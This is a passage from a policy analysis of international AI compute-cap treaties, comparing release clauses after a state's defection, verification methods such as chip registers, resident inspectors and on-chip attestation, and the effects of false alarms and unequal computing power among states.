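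The table shows how other arrangements would change the margin. All the figures are invented and in months.

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Notice | Restart | Total | Breakout | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice period | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Three months' notice | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three months' notice, with preparation during it | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
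| Idle chips kept ready for use | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Chips in sealed storage | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 20 | 9 |
| Chips in sealed storage, but the defector has hidden others | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | −1 |

The third row assumes that half of the restart is preparation, such as reconnecting chips and assembling data, which the loyal states could do during the notice period. To keep cheats from using the same permission, drafters could allow preparation only after a state has formally alleged a breach. A cheat could still make a false allegation, but only openly.

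If every party keeps its unused chips powered and connected, the loyal states can restart sooner, but any party can also break out sooner. In the fourth row, the restart and breakout times are both half as long, but detection and decision take as long as before, so the margin disappears.

Storing the chips under seal doubles both the defector's time and the loyal states' time, which gives the loyal states a margin of nine months. But a defector that has hidden enough other chips can still break out in 10 months, a month before the loyal states finish. Deep cuts in usable chips therefore protect the loyal states only if inspectors can find hidden chips.

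A one-month decision is also optimistic, given that the Iran deal's 35-day dispute process stayed open for more than five years.

### What inspectors could detect, and how soon

Most plans for verifying an AI accord focus on computing hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives three reasons: advanced AI requires it, large clusters of chips are easy to spot, and states can withhold chips from one another, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

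Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that each declared computation happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that declared data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has an undeclared data centre. A state that wants to cheat will choose the check it is most likely to get past, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only 40 per cent in hidden ones, the state would use a hidden data centre and have a 60 per cent chance of escaping detection.

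#### Chip registers

A chip register lists where each AI chip is and who owns it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that governments could track nearly all new chips, because one company makes almost all the advanced processors and three make the fast memory they need. Older chips are harder to track. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

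Smuggling widens the gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

A register exposes a missing chip only when someone next checks, so how soon a violation is detected depends on how often chips are checked. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes some quick spot checks, such as a live video tour of a data centre that an auditor directs, or a demand that the owner return particular chips at short notice. These methods can detect a violation but can't stop one.

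A cheat could also avoid registration by spreading thousands of chips over many small sites, each below the registration threshold, and linking them over the internet. The threshold is 16 H100s in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that the register also cover any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

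In MIRI's simulation, this change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. The cheating party would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one, so MIRI concludes that somebody would very probably expose the project. This estimate is uncertain because the simulation extrapolates to larger scales than anyone has tried.

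#### Inspectors in data centres

Physical inspection is the most familiar method, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now. It takes a lot of labour, and visiting inspectors can't watch a site continuously. If they come every six months on a known date, a cheating party can start a forbidden run the day after they leave. Surprise visits are better because, with a 50 per cent chance of one each month, inspectors have a 75 per cent chance of arriving within the first two months of a run, although they still have to recognise the violation.

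Resident inspectors would be faster. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read messages, code and records of computing jobs, which most of these companies already keep. The usual objection is that the inspectors would learn trade secrets, but the commentary argues that a determined government can already steal most of these.

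This arrangement could plausibly cut the time needed to detect a violation inside an inspected company from months to days. It would do little to detect one in a military laboratory that a government kept closed to inspectors. The commentary relies on chip suppliers' sales records to expose hidden projects, but the estimates of smuggling cast doubt on whether those records would reveal them.

#### Chips that report on themselves

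With on-chip attestation, each AI chip would record what software it runs and sign the record with a secret key built into the chip. In principle, inspectors could detect a forbidden run within hours of its start and learn how large it was. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

Skilled attackers could probably defeat the security features in current chips, and states may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. A government may also distrust features that a rival's company designed. Separate devices that intercept the data passing between chips or measure their power use could avoid some of these problems, because both sides could examine the devices and engineers could fit some versions to existing chips. Many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined attacker.

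In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where tests could run without exposing secrets. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites, so their optimism about the longer term deserves some weight.

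AI Frontiers' commentary is more optimistic about verification today, mainly because it would allow governments and companies much less secrecy. The two views are compatible if governments will let a rival's inspectors read their companies' files, but few would agree to this for military work.

#### Informants and intelligence

Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence need little new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by the draft agreement's lead author, discusses all three. It notes that the American financial regulator's programme has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and suggests that asylum for informants' families might encourage people to come forward.

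A large secret project needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them may talk. But Baker and colleagues caution that whether anyone does depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. No one can predict when a tip will come, either. In the timing example, a tip would help the loyal states a great deal in the first month but would be useless in the ninth.

Someone also has to act on the tip. Scher notes that no state has ever used its right to demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government may hesitate to accuse another publicly on the word of an informant it can't name.

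#### How size affects detection

The table shows how quickly facilities of different sizes, running at full theoretical speed, could reach Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ operations. It also covers 10²⁷ operations, the highest cap among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Real runs would take longer because chips rarely work at full speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power use | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | Visible signs |
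|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | 320 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 3 years | Unusually large cooling plant |
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | 3 hours | 4 months | Difficult to conceal |

Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can usually find facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but do much worse with smaller ones. They rely on a single analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. If a state tries to hide a facility, even one with 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that reactors like those on aircraft carriers might power such a site off the public grid.

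Satellites could therefore help police a cap of 10²⁷ operations but not one of 10²⁴, which a container full of chips could exceed in about four months. A low cap prevents more of the dangerous runs, but the parties would have to rely almost entirely on the chip register and informants to enforce it.

### Training runs that keep getting smaller

Better algorithms will make verification harder. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. If that continues, a training run that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 120 in four years, and those would need little more space than a shipping container.

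Koopmanschap and Barten use "enforcement breaking point" for the training-run size at which a verification method stops working. As training runs shrink, they expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first. Monitoring declared chips and tracking new ones should keep working for smaller runs, because both methods follow individual chips rather than large buildings.

Progress in algorithms also shortens the time available. Suppose the defector in the timing example spends four of its ten months preparing and six training. A year later, training takes only two months, so the defector can break out in six. The loyal states also train faster, which cuts their restart from four months to about 2.7. But detection and decision still take three months, so the loyal states' margin shrinks from three months to about ten days. A release clause that was safe at signing may not be safe a year or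 two later, so the accord should require the parties to re-estimate these times regularly.

The parties could try to slow the progress by banning some research, as Scher and colleagues propose. Their 2026 paper cites a study of the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents of computing power. Scher and colleagues know of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

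Inspectors could watch the researchers instead of the chips. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people do work relevant to frontier AI, and many ideas need larger experiments to confirm that they work. This approach would be less effective if AI systems took over most of the research, because AI systems are much easier to copy and hide than people.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably can't prevent a particular capability forever, but think verification can give governments time to study the most advanced systems and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If so, the remaining parties need the cap to hold only for a limited time, which strengthens the case against abandoning it over one violation.

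### The cost of false alarms

Suppose ten states join the cap, and each state has a 2 per cent chance every year of being wrongly found to have cheated. If any such finding automatically released all the parties, the chance of a false alarm ending the accord would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, each year and about 64 per cent over five years.

Most alarms may be false even if the inspectors are good. Suppose that in a given year each state has a 1 per cent chance of cheating and an almost 2 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheats, each state's chance of setting off a true alarm is 0.8 per cent, so about seven alarms in ten would be false.

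A second, independent check that wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten would reduce the chance of ending the ten-party accord by mistake from 18 to about 2 per cent a year. But it would also miss some real violations, and if it took a month, the margin in the timing example would fall from three months to two.

The parties could respond to doubtful evidence in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest that they ask for an explanation, investigate further, apply more intrusive checks, demand that a suspect data centre pause its work, or impose partial penalties. A pause is especially useful because it stops a defector's progress during the investigation and the parties can lift it if the alarm was false, but it works only on data centres they know about.

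The other parties can also learn from a suspect's refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation from a refusal, and that an accord could make refusal itself a breach. The remaining parties would then have grounds to respond without proving what happened inside the building.

A quick conversation could also clear up some alarms. The incident channel that the United States and China discussed in September 2026 would suit this, but according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), it was not yet operating in mid-November.

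### Whose exit is critical?

Unlike the five states in the example, real states are not equal. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

China's share depends on the counting method. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. In an Epoch AI count of large clusters by location, China had 15 per cent in May 2025 and the United States had about three-quarters. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is public.

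These differences would matter if an accord defined a critical party by its share. With a threshold of 10 per cent, China would be critical by one measure but not by another. Drafters could avoid the dispute by naming the critical parties in the text, but they would then need a procedure to update the list as other countries built more data centres.

The United States and China are both critical if the parties mainly fear falling behind a rival. If either trained without limits, no other state, including the other of the two, would want to stay under the cap for long. China's smaller share of the world's computing power makes little difference to this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at around 20 million H100-equivalents. A tenth of that, about two million, could reach even a cap of 10²⁷ operations in six days at full speed.

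A much smaller state could also break the cap. With 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power, it could perform 10²⁷ operations in about two months. If the parties fear accidents more than rivals, its defection may be nearly as dangerous as China's. But the other states' restraint would still have value, so they would have no reason to abandon the cap in response.

Some places are critical because of what they supply. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If Taiwan's chips reached buyers outside the register, the other parties would soon lose track of the world's computing power, even if nobody in Taiwan trained a large model. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and would be very unlikely to accept it as a party, so the accord would need some other way to bind TSMC. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, and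 South Korea, where two of the three producers of fast memory are based, are critical for the same reason.

These suppliers could do far more to restrain China than to restrain the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If China defected and lost its foreign supplies, it would have to rely largely on the chips it already had. The United States has the largest stock of AI chips, and most of its partners in chip supply are allies. In November 2026 nine of them, including Japan and South Korea, signed an American-led declaration promising joint action against the smuggling of AI technology. It is hard to imagine the same group cutting off the United States.

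### Six clauses compared

Drafters could combine responses to a defection in many ways. The table compares six clauses for a compute cap by how well each would deter defection, how exposed it would leave the loyal parties, and how likely it would be to bring down the accord.

| Clause | Deterrence | Exposure of loyal parties | Risk of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic release of all | Strong against states that value the cap, none against one that wants it gone | Low once inspectors find the breach | High, including from false alarms |
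| Release by vote | Moderate, because the vote may fail | Moderate, and lasts until the vote | Moderate |
| Escalator clause | Moderate, because others can reduce the defector's lead | Moderate | Fairly low, but limits may keep rising |
| Suspension towards the defector only | Weak, unless the defector needs what it would lose | High | Low at first |
| No release, with joint enforcement | Strong against small states, weak against the largest | High if enforcement fails | Low at first, higher if enforcement fails |
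| Release only on a critical party's defection | Strong against critical parties that value the cap, weak against others | Low after a critical party defects, otherwise higher | Moderate |

**Automatic release of all** works best among a few states that all want the accord to last, when a lead of a few months could be decisive and inspectors almost never make mistakes. The loyal states save the month they would otherwise spend deciding, and the defector can't hope to divide them. But any party that comes to dislike the cap could end it for everyone with a single violation.

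**Release by vote** is better when the evidence is doubtful, because the parties can examine it before they give up the accord. The defector must have no vote, the decision must have a deadline, and a majority should be enough, so that no single state can block the release. The drafters could borrow from the Iran deal's snapback and make release the default, so that the cap lapses after 30 days unless a majority of the loyal states vote to keep it.

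An **escalator clause** is most useful if inspectors can measure the defector's run, which the naval powers could not do with Japan's battleships in 1938. Suppose the defector trains at three times the cap, and the clause lets each of the other four states train at twice the cap. If each of their runs carries a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe, instead of the defector's 10 per cent, the total risk is about 24 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the four hold back and 41 per cent in an open race. The four would also still have a limit they could tighten later, although tightening it would not undo what each state had learned from runs above the cap.

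**Suspending the accord towards the defector only** suits an accord that gives its members benefits they would miss, such as chips, safety research or access to other states' best models. The other members can also easily reverse the suspension if they were wrong about the breach.

**No release, with joint enforcement** makes the most sense if accidents are the main danger. In the example, the loyal states keep the risk at 10 per cent, and they could lower it further by stopping the defector's run before it finishes. Cutting off chip supplies would seriously hurt nearly any state except the United States. Enforcement also burdens the states that carry it out. If they failed to stop a leading power, it would pull ahead while the cap held them back, and they might then leave one after another.

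**Release only on a critical party's defection** reflects the unequal distribution of computing power among states. If the United States and China are the only critical parties, and each has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a false alarm, automatic release would have about a 4 per cent yearly chance of wrongly ending the accord, however many other states joined. Each would know that its own violation would free the other. Smaller parties would need a separate deterrent, such as the loss of their chip supply, and they might resent an accord that only those two governments could end.

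The quality of verification should influence which clause the drafters choose. Automatic release and an escalator clause both need accurate measurements of activity inside data centres. Harack and colleagues think states could have these after some years of work. Until then, it is probably safest to allow release only after a critical party defects, and only by a vote with a short deadline, while the parties respond to smaller defections through joint enforcement. But if the defector can finish its run before the others detect it, decide and restart, no release clause will protect them. Limiting how many chips each state may hold would then help them more, because breaking out would take longer.
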